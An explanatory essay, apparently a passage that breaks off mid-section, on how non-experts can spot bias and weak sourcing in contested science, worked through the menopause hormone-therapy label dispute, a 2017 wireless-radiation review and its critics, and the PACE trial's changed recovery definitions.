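# Spotting bias and weak sourcing in contested scientific claims, and whether the skill can be taught

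## What a non-expert can check when scientists disagree

People without specialist training often have to take a position in a scientific dispute, as when a patient must choose a treatment on which doctors disagree or a juror hears two experts contradict each other. Few of them can redo the analysis, so they go by outward features, such as a hostile tone or a citation that turns out not to contain the claim. A *warning sign*, or red flag, is a feature of an argument or its sourcing that readers take as evidence of bias or error. A *contested scientific claim* is an empirical claim that people with relevant credentials, or organised groups, publicly dispute. Epistemology (the philosophical study of knowledge) and psychology both address how well warning signs separate sound claims from unsound ones, and whether people can learn to use them.

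### Hormone therapy after menopause

Hormone therapy replaces some of the oestrogen that the body stops making at menopause. It relieves hot flashes, and doctors once also prescribed it to prevent heart disease. The Women's Health Initiative (WHI), a large US research programme, tested that second use in two randomised trials of women aged 50 to 79. One trial gave oestrogen plus a progestin (a synthetic hormone that protects the womb) to women with a uterus, and the other gave oestrogen alone to women without one. According to the US drug regulator, the FDA (2025), investigators stopped the combined trial in 2002 because of breast cancer and the oestrogen-only trial in 2004 because of strokes and a lack of benefit to the heart. The FDA then changed the labels of the whole class of drugs, which eventually carried a boxed warning, the most prominent safety warning on a US prescription medicine.

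Critics of that warning have a good case. FDA commissioner Makary and three agency colleagues made it in *Updated Labeling for Menopausal Hormone Therapy*, an opinion article published in the medical journal JAMA in November 2025. They point out that the average trial participant was 63, while women who seek help for hot flashes are generally younger than 60. They put the increase in breast cancer at one extra nonfatal diagnosis per 1,000 women treated per year, and they attribute it to a progestin that doctors now seldom use.

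The trials' defenders also have a good case. In the Women's Health Initiative's *News from the WHI Study*, the investigators reply that the other formulations lack comparable trial evidence, and that guideline writers should put clinical trials ahead of "flawed observational studies", which compare women who chose hormones with women who did not. Much of the disagreement is over what a doctor should assume about a newer product that nobody has tested on that scale.

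Both camps can quote the same trials accurately, so a reader who sees only one side's account will probably find it convincing. *Estrogens and breast cancer*, a review article, reports that after more than 20 years of follow-up the women on oestrogen alone had 22% less breast cancer than those on placebo, while oestrogen plus progestin raised the risk. The Women's Health Initiative's *WHI response to FDA Expert Panel on MHT use* (2025) reports that once the investigators had complete data for the treatment period of the oestrogen-plus-progestin trial, the increase in heart attacks was no longer statistically significant and the increase in breast cancer had become significant.

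By late 2026 the FDA had moved a long way towards the critics' position. In November 2025 it asked manufacturers to remove cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia from the boxed warning. It approved six revised labels in February 2026 and three more on 30 October, according to EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026). The change is limited because the heart disease and breast cancer risks stay in the label's Warnings and Precautions section, and systemic oestrogen-alone products keep a boxed warning about endometrial cancer, according to the FDA's patient page, *Hormone Replacement Therapies Can Help Women with Bothersome Menopausal Symptoms*.

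There is now fairly broad agreement on using hormones to treat menopause symptoms. Penn State's *The Medical Minute* (2026) reports that the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists recommends them as a first-line treatment for hot flashes, and that patients typically start before 60 or within ten years of menopause. That agreement doesn't extend to using hormones to prevent chronic disease. The consumer group Public Citizen notes that the US Preventive Services Task Force has consistently recommended against this use.

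### The warning signs

Six signs come up again and again in disputes like this one. (The psychologists Stephan Lewandowsky and Dorothy Bishop have published a longer list, of ten red flags.)

*Adversarial tone* is hostility or ridicule towards opponents. At an FDA panel in July 2025, the obstetrician JoAnn Pinkerton, who wanted warning labels on menopause treatments removed, told the agency, "Please stop harming women." The pharmacologist Adriane Fugh-Berman, who doubted the case for removal, called the event "theater" (NHPR, *Warning labels on menopause treatments 'scare women', doctors tell FDA*, 2025). Both sides were harsh, so a listener could not tell from their tone which was right.

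*Dismissal of data* means setting evidence aside without showing what is wrong with it. The commissioner, Marty Makary, told the same panel that "medical dogma" had kept hormones from more than fifty million women, a phrase that does not address the trial results behind doctors' reluctance (the JAMA article does discuss them). The WHI investigators had a reason for the phrase "flawed observational studies", although it also looks like dismissal. Women who choose hormones may differ in health or income from women who do not. On breast cancer, early observational studies linked oestrogen alone with a 6% to 37% higher risk, whereas the trial found a lower risk.

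An *unsupported presumption* is a premise that an argument needs but that is given without evidence. In a February 2026 press release, the FDA wrote that only a small fraction of the women who could benefit from hormones were using them, and compared 2 million prescriptions with 41 million American women aged 45 to 64. This comparison gives the right fraction only if nearly all 41 million could benefit. The agency's notice three months earlier cited a survey in which about 34% of women in that age range had moderate to severe hot flashes or night sweats, which would be about 14 million women. On that count, one candidate in seven received a prescription, not the one in twenty implied by the press release. Both figures may point to under-use, though to different degrees.

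*Selective citation* is citing the evidence that favours a conclusion and leaving out the evidence that does not. When Makary announced the label change, he cited a paper's finding that more than 40 observational studies showed 30% to 50% less coronary heart disease. The news outlet KTVZ reported that he left out the paper's sentence on randomised trials, which had shown a null effect.

*Sources that do not support the claim* can differ from it a little or a lot. Makary and colleagues write of a 50% to 60% reduction in "bone fractures" and cite a 1980 paper whose title mentions only the hip and lower forearm. In this mild case, the source appears to support a narrower claim. In a bad case, the source contains no such finding, or the opposite one, and later papers copy the mistake, a pattern called citation distortion.

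An *undisclosed interest* is a stake in the outcome, such as fees or a business, that a speaker does not declare. Inside Health Policy's *FDA To Proceed With ‘Expert Panels’ Amid HRT Conflict Concerns* reports that members of the FDA's "expert panels" need not disclose conflicts of interest, unlike members of formal advisory committees. Stop Cancer Fund's *F.D.A. Panel to Reassess Hormone Therapy Warnings* describes one critic's worry that some panellists run exclusive practices that treat menopause with hormones. On the other side, Fugh-Berman has worked as a paid expert witness against hormone manufacturers. NHPR disclosed this to its readers, who may still want to weigh it.

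A reader can check for selective citation, sources that don't fit the claim, and undisclosed interests by consulting documents outside the text, such as the cited paper or a disclosure statement. Two readers with opposite sympathies ought to get the same answer. Readers judge tone and dismissive wording from the text alone, and whether a sentence counts as "dismissive" depends a good deal on who is reading. With an unsupported presumption, a reader can see from the text that the author offers no evidence, but has to search elsewhere to find out whether any exists.

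A reader with no medical training can compare the JAMA article with the FDA's notice of the same day in five minutes. The article tells doctors that "all of the underlying adverse event information" will stay in the package insert. The notice lists removal of the probable dementia warning among the changes to the labelling as a whole. The two statements may be compatible, if the trial results remain in another part of the insert, but a doctor who read only the article would not learn that the dementia warning was being removed from the label entirely.

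Checks also turn up minor errors. KTVZ noted that Makary had named the wrong journal, *Cancer* instead of *The Cancer Journal*. *How Should We Critique Research?*, an essay on gwern.net, argues that a criticism is as important as its chance of changing a decision based on the research. By that rule, the wrong journal name, which changes no prescriptions, matters far less than the missing sentence about randomised trials, since a null result in those trials might change many.

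### Judging a whole field

Some readers try to judge whether a field deserves trust instead of evaluating the individual claim. *Some Heuristics for Evaluating the Soundness of the Academic Mainstream*, a 2011 post on the online reasoning forum LessWrong, proposes two tests for this.

One test is whether the field has "low-hanging fruit", meaning research questions that are both interesting and doable. While such questions remain, capable people can make a career out of honest work. When they run out, professors are unlikely to say so and resign, so they keep producing papers that look scholarly but have less and less content. The post's example is the Bogdanoff affair, in which two brothers obtained doctorates and published in peer-reviewed physics journals, though several physicists could not clearly tell their work from nonsense.

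The other test is whether anyone has an ideological or financial stake in the answer. The post quotes Thomas Hobbes, who thought people agree about geometry because it "crosses no man's ambition, profit, or lust". According to the post, failing this test is worse, because a field without good questions tends to inflate its results, while a field under ideological pressure can lose its sound core altogether. Macroeconomics fails both tests. Nutrition has little ideology but is almost impossible to study cleanly. Historical linguistics is an exception, because its specialists firmly reject unsound methods for dating the oldest language families even though they have none of their own.

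A commenter pointed out that nobody can test such heuristics without independently knowing the truth about each discipline. Otherwise, one can only compare the heuristics' results with other people's opinions. Climate science illustrates the problem. Based on the ideology test, the post advised against dismissing climate contrarians out of hand. Another commenter, a former sceptic, had used basic physics to check several of the contrarians' stock arguments, including those about the accuracy of the temperature record and natural causes of warming, and found the academic researchers right every time. The post's writer could not think of one ideologically charged field with reliably sound scholarship; readers suggested AIDS research and vaccines.

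The tests also can't show who is right within a field. Drug companies, menopause clinics, plaintiffs' lawyers and politicians all have an interest in hormone therapy. The subject therefore fails the interest test badly, but this gives a reader no reason to favour either side.

### How much a sign is worth

The *diagnostic value* of a warning sign is how much more often it appears with unsound claims than with sound ones. It is usually expressed as a likelihood ratio, the sign's frequency among unsound claims divided by its frequency among sound ones. If the ratio is 1, the sign doesn't help distinguish unsound claims from sound ones, however many bad papers display it.

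These figures are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose 300 of 1,000 contested claims are unsound. A harsh tone accompanies 60% of the unsound claims and 40% of the sound ones. In 30% of unsound cases and 5% of sound ones, the cited source does not contain the claim.

| Sign (invented figures) | Unsound claims with the sign | Sound claims with the sign | Likelihood ratio | Chance of being unsound if the sign is present | Chance if it is absent |
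|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh tone | 180 of 300 | 280 of 700 | 1.5 | 39% | 22% |
| Claim missing from cited source | 90 of 300 | 35 of 700 | 6 | 72% | 24% |

Harsh tone occurs in 460 texts, of which 180 are unsound, so finding it should raise a reader's estimate that a text is unsound from 30% to 39%. The missing claim occurs in 125 texts, of which 90 are unsound, so finding it should raise the estimate to 72%. In general, a reader can multiply the starting odds by how many times as common the sign is in unsound texts as in sound ones. For the missing claim, that number is 6. A 30% chance is odds of 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43, and 0.43 times 6 is about 2.6, which is a 72% chance.

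A citation that passes the check is only mild reassurance, because 210 of the 300 unsound claims cite their sources correctly and are wrong for some other reason. The result also depends on how common unsound claims are in the field. If only 5% were unsound, the same missing citation would raise the chance that a claim is unsound to 24%, so the claim would still probably be sound.

Two warning signs that tend to occur together provide less evidence than two independent ones. Suppose dismissal of data, like harsh language, occurs in 60% of unsound texts and 40% of sound ones. Each sign alone then multiplies the odds that a text is unsound by 1.5. Applying both multipliers gives a 49% chance that a text with both signs is unsound, but this is valid only if, within each group, harsh writers are no more likely than mild ones to dismiss data. In practice, angry writers tend to do both. If 162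 of the 180 harsh unsound texts and 224 of the 280 harsh sound texts also dismiss data, then 162 of the 386 texts with both signs are unsound, or 42%. The second sign therefore raises the probability by only three percentage points, from 39%, instead of ten.

Researchers can also count the same evidence more than once. Gompel (2026), in *Letter to the editor*, objected that a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier studies) of hormones and breast cancer included the WHI trials several times although they concerned the same women, and left large studies out of its tables despite citing them. Anyone can check the second complaint by comparing the tables with the reference list.

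### Confirmation bias and blanket suspicion

*Confirmation bias* is seeking or interpreting evidence in a way that favours what one already believes. It can affect which warning signs a reader notices, even when the signs are real. Someone who distrusts the FDA will notice Makary's missing sentence, and someone who distrusts the FDA's critics will notice Fugh-Berman's court fees. According to the gwern.net essay, confirmation bias is always easiest to see in other people.

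Checkable signs give only limited help against this, because the reader still chooses which claims to check. On the invented figures above, a sound claim fails the citation check 5% of the time, so a reader who checks ten sound claims from the side they dislike has about a 40% chance of finding at least one failure. If they check nothing from their own side, they will find no failures there and will still feel that they have been thorough.

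The opposite danger is to suspect everyone equally. The essay lists several dozen faults that a critic could allege against a study and warns that someone who has learned the list can use it against any study, whether or not the faults are relevant. People who have just learned about logical fallacies do something similar, which the essay calls "fallacy bingo".

*Discernment* is the ability to tell sound claims from unsound ones. *Blanket suspicion* is lower trust in both alike, and it can look like discernment if nobody measures trust in sound claims. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that readers accept 80% of sound claims and 50% of unsound ones. One lesson lowers those rates to 60% and 30%, while a different lesson would instead lower them to 78% and 30%. A test that used only unsound claims would rate the two lessons equally successful. But if 700 of 1,000 claims are sound, readers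 judge 710 correctly before any lesson, 630 after the first lesson, and 756 after the second.

The old hormone labels had this kind of defect. They put much the same alarming words on a low-dose vaginal cream, which acts locally, as on pills that affect the whole body. Pinkerton described a patient who read the list of cancers and other diseases on the tube and threw it away. Monica Christmas, a gynaecologist at The Menopause Society, wanted the boxed warning removed from the vaginal products but hesitated over the systemic ones. She told NHPR that the risk from those is low for most people, "but it's not zero".

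## A paper on wireless radiation and child development

In May 2017, *Child Development*, a respected psychology journal, published a review article that linked wireless radiation with autism, cancer and many other conditions. Cindy Sage, who owns an environmental consulting firm, wrote it with Ernesto Burgio of the International Society of Doctors for Environment. They stated that phones, Wi-Fi and similar sources "are widely documented to cause potentially harmful health impacts" in the young, and they recommended wired devices for schools. The *Express*, a British newspaper, asked readers whether wireless technology could be "causing MAJOR health problems in your children".

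The physicist David Robert Grimes and the psychologist Dorothy Bishop wrote a reply, *Distinguishing polemic from commentary in science* (2017). It called the claims "devoid of merit" and set out nine questions to ask of any causal claim, with the article as the worked example. They wrote for editors and reviewers, so whether a lay reader could have used the questions is a separate matter. BuzzFeed reported that the journal reclassified the article as a "commentary" and accepted a shorter version of the reply.

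In a 2018 blog post, the statistician Andrew Gelman was most struck by where the article had been published. It contained no psychology, and he would have expected it in a journal such as *Health Physics*, whose reviewers know the subject. It had appeared in a special section on mobile technology, and he learned from a web search that one of the section's two editors, the Swedish oncologist Lennart Hardell, was known for saying that mobile phones raise the risk of brain tumours. "So now we know how the paper got published," Gelman wrote. He was guessing from Hardell's views and cited no record of how the editors handled the manuscript. Any reader could have made the same search in a minute, but none of the nine questions would have prompted it.

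### The nine questions

*Is there a plausible mechanism for the effect?* Sage and Burgio write repeatedly of damage to DNA. Radiation damages DNA directly when each photon (the packet in which it delivers energy) can knock electrons out of molecules, as an X-ray photon can. A photon's energy is proportional to its frequency (E = hν, where h is a constant), so dividing two frequencies gives the ratio of their photon energies. A photon of red light, at about 4 × 10¹⁴ Hz, has roughly 68,000 times the energy of a photon at the highest Wi-Fi frequency, 5.9 × 10⁹ Hz, and even red light doesn't knock electrons out of molecules.

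A lay reader can do that division but needs a physicist to know it is the right calculation. It also rules out only direct damage. In *A review of potential health risks of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure*, Dogra, Rajput and colleagues (2026) accept that the photons are too weak to break DNA but discuss an indirect route through oxidative stress, an excess of reactive molecules in cells. Studies of people have not consistently confirmed this route. One commenter on Gelman's post thought it was rarely useful to ask whether a mechanism is plausible, because the answer is almost always yes if "plausible" means only that no physical law forbids it. Another wanted to ask first whether there is a measurable effect at all.

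*Does evidence come from peer-reviewed sources?* For many of the article's claims, the only source is the BioInitiative Report, a compilation that was never peer-reviewed and whose lead author is Sage. A lay reader could have spotted this in the reference list, where BuzzFeed counted six other works by Sage among 59 references. Peer review is an awkward test here, though, because the article itself had passed it, by Sage's account, while Grimes and Bishop first released their reply as a preprint that had not been peer-reviewed.

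*Are all relevant studies considered?* In a systematic review, researchers fix their search terms and standards in advance and report everything the search finds. Sage and Burgio did not do this, and a lay reader who knew to look for a search method would have noticed. Identifying the missing studies takes a specialist. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to review linking wireless technology to childhood development*, the neuroscientist Patrick Haggard said that the article left out several well-conducted studies that had found no effect on cognition. Sue Fletcher-Watson, who knows the research on children and technology, thought the studies looked cherry-picked, but said she could be certain only after doing a systematic review herself.

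In their own response, Grimes and Bishop rely on four expert bodies, including the Health Council of the Netherlands, that had judged the BioInitiative Report unbalanced. Those judgements date from 2008 and 2009, so they concern the report's 2007 edition. The article cites the 2012 edition, which, according to Grimes and Bishop, reprints the 2007 edition in full and answers none of the criticism.

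*Are results of specific studies misrepresented?* Sage and Burgio cite Interphone, a 13-country study of phone use among people with and without brain tumours, as support for a link with cancer, but its investigators had found no overall increase in risk. Elwood and Karipidis (2026), in *Health risks of radiofrequency electromagnetic fields, and the World Health Organization's programme*, report that it included 5,190 patients and 7,658 controls, and mention a small increase in risk among people with the most hours of calls. A lay reader could have found the mismatch with Sage and Burgio's claim by looking up the study's summary, and this is probably the check on the list that best repays ten minutes. The result for the heaviest users is harder to assess, because Grimes and Bishop say that biases in the data make it impossible to interpret, and only someone trained in epidemiology could judge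 whether that is fair.

*Are there claims of impacts on multiple diseases and disorders?* Readers can check this by counting. Grimes and Bishop list claims about cancer, immune and metabolic dysfunction, sleep disorders, headaches, seizures, heart symptoms, addictive behaviour, fatigue, autism, ADHD and sperm damage. But a true claim can fail this test badly. Tobacco smoke causes a dozen or more cancers as well as heart disease, stroke and emphysema, so a reader in 1960 who relied on this test would have been suspicious of the case against cigarettes.

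*Are causal claims based on experiment, correlation or analogy?* Sage and Burgio used analogy for autism. They argue that many traits seen in autism are "similar or identical" to those that everyday wireless exposure produces. Grimes and Bishop compare this to reasoning that the sun causes fever because going out in it makes people hot. An attentive lay reader could catch the fault, because Sage and Burgio's article describes no study of wireless exposure in relation to autism or ADHD.

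*Is technical, scientific terminology used to obfuscate rather than clarify?* Sage and Burgio warn of "disrupted mitochondrial and immune functions, and depleted glutathione reserves", among much else, and draw on epigenetics, the study of lasting changes in how genes work that don't alter the DNA sequence. A lay reader would notice the jargon but could not tell whether it was padding or simply how biologists write. The critics' objection that Sage and Burgio use "epigenetics" loosely is also open to challenge. The critics reserve the word for changes that persist across generations, but many biologists also use it for changes that cells pass on when they divide within one body.

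*What are the academic credentials and track record of the authors?* A reader could learn from the title page and a search that neither had an academic post or much peer-reviewed work. *Is there conflict of interest?* A reader could also see that the article carried no statement of interests. The psychologist Rosa Hoekstra told the Science Media Centre that Sage's consultancy might be a conflict. Grimes and Bishop name no specific conflict and say only that others have raised concerns about the BioInitiative Report, which is weak grounds for suspecting two named people. The version that *Child Development* accepted leaves out the questions on credentials and interests.

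Sage defended the article to BuzzFeed. She said that the BioInitiative Report was "not debunked" and that its great strength was its independence from governments, industry and professional societies. She also said that the journal had invited, reviewed and accepted the article, and that neither critic had a record in bioelectromagnetic research, since Bishop studied children's language and Grimes was a physicist who wrote opinion pieces. She was right that the critics had no record in the field, but that doesn't correct the article's account of Interphone. In the remarks BuzzFeed printed, she didn't address Interphone or the argument about photon energy.

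### What the evidence shows now

A badly argued article can still have a true conclusion. The World Health Organization (WHO) commissioned a set of systematic reviews on this radiation, and twelve came out between 2023 and 2025. *Assessment of WHO-commissioned systematic reviews on health effects of RF-EMF* (2025), by BERENIS, the Swiss expert group on electromagnetic fields, evaluates them. Observational studies of people showed no sign of harm for cancer, cognition, reproduction or symptoms. Confidence in most of those results was low, but it was moderate for tumours of the brain and head in phone users. Elwood and Karipidis point out that moderate is the highest grade observational research can get under the reviewers' scheme. They add that the rate of glioma, a brain cancer, fell slightly in New Zealand between 1995 and 2020, while mobile phones went from uncommon to nearly universal.

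The reviewers of the animal studies, by contrast, expressed high confidence that exposure increased gliomas and a rare heart tumour in male rats. According to Elwood and Karipidis, critics have objected that these reviewers stressed isolated positive findings and relied on two flawed experiments. Elwood and Karipidis are not neutral, since both worked on the reviews of cancer in people and Karipidis belongs to the commission that writes the international exposure guidelines. Critics on the opposite side see these overlapping roles as a reason for distrust, and argue in *The WHO-commissioned systematic reviews on health effects of radiofrequency radiation* (2025) that the whole set of reviews provides "no assurance of safety".

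The Swiss group BERENIS concluded that the evidence was too weak and too mixed for firm conclusions, though it saw "hardly any indication" of substantial harm to healthy people at permitted exposures. ARPANSA, the Australian radiation regulator, summarised that document under the heading *WHO-commissioned Systematic Reviews Show No Health Risks from Everyday RF EMF Exposure* (2026), which is firmer than anything BERENIS wrote. Alarming headlines can also overstate their sources. Environmental Health News' *Scientific review links cell phone radiation to negative pregnancy outcomes* (2026) covers a new review that, in the outlet's own summary, found evidence "suggesting potential risks" such as preterm birth. BERENIS had found no such effect in studies of people, but it still advised treating pregnant women as potentially vulnerable because of reduced birth weights in laboratory animals.

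There is surprisingly little evidence on child development, the subject of the 2017 article. The WHO-commissioned review of observational studies on cognition found five to include, most of them on children, and none of the twelve reviews was about autism. In 2026, *Shielding the First 24 Postnatal Months of Life* was still proposing a study that would follow infants' exposure and later autism diagnoses. The paper warns against reading the parallel rise of wireless devices and autism diagnoses as cause and effect. It also cites an experiment in which long exposure altered the growth of human brain tissue in a dish and switched on genes associated with autism, through an epigenetic mechanism that a drug could largely block. This single laboratory result doesn't yet show an effect in children, but it offers more of a mechanism than Grimes and Bishop found in the 2017 article. Sage and Burgio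 were wrong to call the harm "widely documented" in 2017, even if later studies document it.

### The same questions asked of a critic

Grimes and Bishop judged the article before they had their list of questions. They write that the questions occurred to them while they were considering how to justify so damning a judgement. The article fails all nine to some degree, which is unsurprising because they drew the questions from its faults. They did not try the questions on sound papers, so it is unclear how well each one distinguishes weak papers from sound ones. They caution that no single question is enough, but give no rule for how many failures should count. Some of the failures also share a cause, since reliance on Sage's own report accounts for most of the trouble with peer review and much of the missing evidence.

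Grimes's own work later became a test case. In December 2021 he published a review of wireless radiation and cancer in *JAMA Oncology*. Louis Slesin, whose newsletter Microwave News has long been critical of official assurances about this radiation, criticised it in *Four Reasons Why David Grimes’s RF-Cancer Review Must Be Retracted*. Slesin objected that Grimes was a physicist with no background in epidemiology or toxicology, and that the review dismissed a $30 million US government animal study without citing it. Grimes had listed an Oxford affiliation, but the head of the department told Slesin that Grimes had no formal one. Grimes had also disclosed a video for the phone company Vodafone, describing it as a rebuttal of the rumour that 5G networks caused COVID-19. By Slesin's timing, the first 20 seconds dealt with the rumour and the next two minutes endorsed 5G's safety.

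Microwave News reported that other opponents told the journal the review "cherry-picks studies, misrepresents study findings", much the same criticism Grimes had made of Sage and Burgio. *Evidence Base on the Potential Carcinogenicity of Radiofrequency Radiation* (Carpenter, Hardell and Sage, 2022) was one of the critical letters. Two of its three writers had themselves been criticised in 2017, one as editor of the special section and the other as an author. The journal's editor declined to retract the review, seeing no sign of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. In April 2022 Grimes issued a fuller disclosure that included interests he had "inadvertently" omitted.

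So a hostile reader could run Grimes's review through the checklist and fail it on credentials and interests with good evidence, and on omissions and misrepresentation with at least an arguable case. Yet on cancer in people, the WHO-commissioned reviews came out closer to Grimes than to his accusers. Interests do carry some information, since Elwood and Karipidis cite evidence that industry-supported studies are less likely to find risks. Credentials and affiliations are easy for a lay reader to check, and in this dispute each side could use them against the other. (Fake experts and cherry-picking are also two of the five techniques of science denial known by the acronym FLICC.)

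Gelman thought the critique reasonable, though he admitted that he had not read either article in detail. He wrote that he cared about transparency, meaning that others can see what the researchers did, rather than peer review. He thought the questions on missing studies, misrepresented results and obscure language were about transparency, and those on credentials and interests partly so. He conceded that someone can do a "crappy study", share all the data and still be wrong. A commenter doubted that shared data help much unless the researchers also publish their plan beforehand, because they may have dropped inconvenient measurements before sharing.

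The rat tumour findings show why a published plan is useful. The reviewers of the animal studies had registered and published their protocol, so Elwood and Karipidis could report that the methods in the finished review differed from it. A reader with no training in toxicology could find the differences by comparing the two documents. Specialists would still have to judge whether the differences matter and whether tumours in rats are good evidence about people.

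## The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome

Chronic fatigue syndrome, also known as myalgic encephalomyelitis (ME), is a disabling illness of unknown cause that exertion typically makes worse. PACE, a British trial that cost about £5 million of public money, compared four treatments for it. The investigators were university specialists, and many of their fiercest critics were patients. A reader who trusted the people with university posts would have ended up close to the evidence on cancer in the wireless-radiation dispute, but would have accepted a recovery rate in PACE at least three times as high as the one the trial's original plan gives.

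### Four groups and two questionnaires

By the late 1990s a few small trials had suggested that cognitive behaviour therapy and graded exercise could help, but patient organisations had not accepted either treatment. White, Chalder and Sharpe (2015), in *The planning, implementation and publication of a complex intervention trial*, describe how they redesigned PACE with the charity Action for ME, whose members had rated pacing, a third approach, the most helpful. The charity's chief executive joined the committee that managed the trial.

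The investigators recruited 641 adults from six specialist clinics in England and Scotland and randomly assigned them to four groups. The control group received only specialist medical care. The other three received the same care plus up to 15 sessions with a therapist. In behaviour therapy, the therapist questioned patients' fears about activity and encouraged them to do gradually more. In graded exercise, patients built up an activity such as walking in planned steps. These two therapies rest on the theory that fear of exertion and lost fitness keep patients ill. In pacing, patients learned to stay within the energy they had, on the theory that the illness is physical. Pacing did no better than the control on the main measures, so the comparisons below leave it out.

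Patients knew which treatment they were getting, and the two main outcomes were their own ratings of physical function and fatigue. The physical-function scale covers ten activities, such as walking 100 metres, and runs from 0 to 100 in steps of five. The fatigue questionnaire has eleven items, each with four answers from "less than usual" to "much more than usual". Researchers can score it in two ways. Binary scoring counts an item as 1 if the patient answers "more than usual" or "much more than usual", for a maximum of 11. Graded scoring gives each item 0 to 3, for a maximum of 33. To enter the trial, a patient needed a physical-function score of 65 or less and a binary fatigue score of 6 or more.

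*The Lancet* published the main results in 2011. After a year, average scores had improved in every group, and significantly more with behaviour therapy and graded exercise. Wilshire, Kindlon and colleagues (2018) recount in *Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome* that the investigators classed 59% of the behaviour-therapy group and 61% of the graded-exercise group as improved, against 45% of the control group. White, Goldsmith and colleagues (2013) reported in *Recovery from chronic fatigue syndrome after treatments given in the PACE trial* that 22% of patients in each therapy group had recovered, compared with 7% of the control group.

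### How the definitions changed

A trial protocol is the plan that researchers publish before they have results, partly so that nobody can later pick whichever measure makes the treatment look best. *Protocol for the PACE trial* (White, Sharpe and colleagues, 2007) defined both improvement and recovery, but the papers reporting the results used different definitions.

| | Protocol, 2007 | Published papers, 2011 and 2013 |
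|---|---|---|
| Improved: physical function | 75 or more, or up by half | Up by 8 points |
| Improved: fatigue | 3 or less out of 11, or down by half | Down by 2 points out of 33 |
| Recovered: physical function | 85 or more | 60 or more |
| Recovered: fatigue | 3 or less out of 11 | 18 or less out of 33 |
| Recovered: overall health | "Very much better" | "Much better" or "very much better" |
| Recovered: diagnosis | Fits none of three definitions of the illness | No longer fits the definition used for entry |

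The published definition of improvement was much easier to meet on fatigue than the protocol's. Suppose a patient first answers "much more than usual" to all eleven items and a year later answers "more than usual" to two of them. The graded score falls from 33 to 31, which is enough to count as improvement under the published definition. Under the protocol's binary scoring, the patient still scores 11 out of 11 and hasn't improved. On physical function, a patient who started at 40 needed to reach 60 under the protocol but only 50 under the published definition. That definition required a gain of 8 points, which in practice meant 10 because the scale moves in steps of five.

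The recovery threshold for physical function fell from 85 to 60, which is below 65, the maximum score for entering the trial. A patient could therefore join at 65, get worse, finish at 60 and still pass the recovery test on that scale. The entry and recovery criteria for fatigue also overlapped. A patient who answered "more than usual" on seven items and "no more than usual" on the other four scored 18 and passed the recovery test. The same answers scored 7 under the binary scoring used for entry, high enough to join the trial.

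Neither overlap was enough to make a patient "recovered". The patient also had to feel at least "much better" and no longer fit the entry definition of the illness. Someone who still met both entry limits would normally have failed that last test, but someone who met only one could pass. A patient whose physical function had fallen from 65 to 60 could therefore count as recovered if fatigue had eased enough.

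The investigators, White and colleagues, argued in their 2013 paper that about half of working-age people would fall short of 85. They put the lower edge of the normal range at 60, one standard deviation (a measure of spread) below the average in a survey of English adults, which had an average of 84 and a standard deviation of 24. Wilshire and colleagues reply that the survey included very old and chronically ill people, and that without them the normal range is, if anything, narrower than the investigators had first thought. They also point out that 60 is close to 57, the average score of patients with Class II heart failure, a mild form of the disease. The trial protocol had used the same method but put one standard deviation below the average at about 70.

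The timing of the changes is also disputed. The investigators replaced the protocol's definition of overall improvement in May 2010, several months after they finished collecting data but before anyone analysed the outcomes. Walwyn, Potts and colleagues set out the revised analysis plan in *A randomised trial of adaptive pacing therapy, cognitive behaviour therapy, graded exercise* in November 2013, more than two years after the main results. The investigators have said only that they changed the recovery definition before the analysis. Wilshire and colleagues found no published evidence that the trial's steering committee approved that change.

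### The results under the original plan

Outsiders could not calculate the results under the trial's protocol until 2016, when the university that ran the trial had to release some of the data. These are the rates side by side.

| | Behaviour therapy | Graded exercise | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved, as published | 59% | 61% | 45% |
| Improved, by the protocol | 20% | 21% | 10% |
| Recovered, as published | 22% | 22% | 7% |
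| Recovered, by the protocol | 7% | 4% | 3% |

Nobody seriously disputes the improvement figures, since the investigators posted matching ones on the university's website in 2016. The figures are less damning than they look because the looser definition raised the rate in every group, including the control. The gap between therapy and control was 14 to 16 percentage points as published. By the protocol's definition it is 10 or 11 points, and patients who had either therapy were still about twice as likely to improve as those in the control group.

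The change matters more for recovery. With about 160 patients in each group, 7%, 4% and 3% are roughly eleven, six and five people. Differences that small could easily be due to chance, and under the original definition, the results do not support the claim that a fifth of patients recover with these therapies.

Whether the difference in improvement is statistically significant depends on how many comparisons the analysis corrects for, and specialists disagree about that number. The p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if the treatments did not differ) was 0.015 for behaviour therapy and 0.010 for graded exercise. Researchers who make many comparisons often require a smaller p-value, because each comparison is another chance of a false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual limit of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. The limit is 0.008 for the six comparisons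 in the protocol, which neither therapy meets; 0.010 for the five in the later analysis plan, which graded exercise just meets; and 0.025 for two, which both meet.

The 2007 protocol only partly supports the six-way correction that Wilshire and colleagues present as required. It lists six comparisons, but it sets the significance threshold for the main outcomes at 0.05 and names no correction. The reanalysts took the Bonferroni method from the 2013 analysis plan, which they otherwise refuse to accept as a substitute for the protocol. Both results would have been significant under the 2007 text alone.

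Their stronger evidence comes from measures that did not depend on patients' opinions. After a year, the graded-exercise group walked only about 30 metres farther in six minutes than the control group, and nearly a third of the exercise group had not completed the test. Patients who had behaviour therapy walked no farther than the controls. Neither therapy improved fitness on a step test, reduced days lost from work or cut the number of people on illness benefits. The investigators published the fitness results four years after the main ones.

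Patients who know they are getting a favoured treatment tend to report more improvement. The participants' manual for behaviour therapy called it "a powerful and safe treatment", and the graded-exercise manual made a similar promise. Wilshire and colleagues cite a review of trials in which patients who knew their treatment reported benefits 0.56 standard deviations larger than patients who did not. That difference is large enough to account for much of what PACE found.

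### The fight over the data

Under Britain's Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request information held by public bodies, including universities. These bodies can refuse a request as "vexatious", which broadly means that it would cause disruption or distress out of proportion to its value. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) rules on complaints, and a tribunal hears appeals.

In May 2014 Queen Mary University of London, the trial's main sponsor, first used this ground to refuse a PACE request. According to ICO's *Queen Mary University of London* (2015), the requester had asked about the timing of changes to the recovery criteria. The ICO upheld the refusal but found that the university had answered late.

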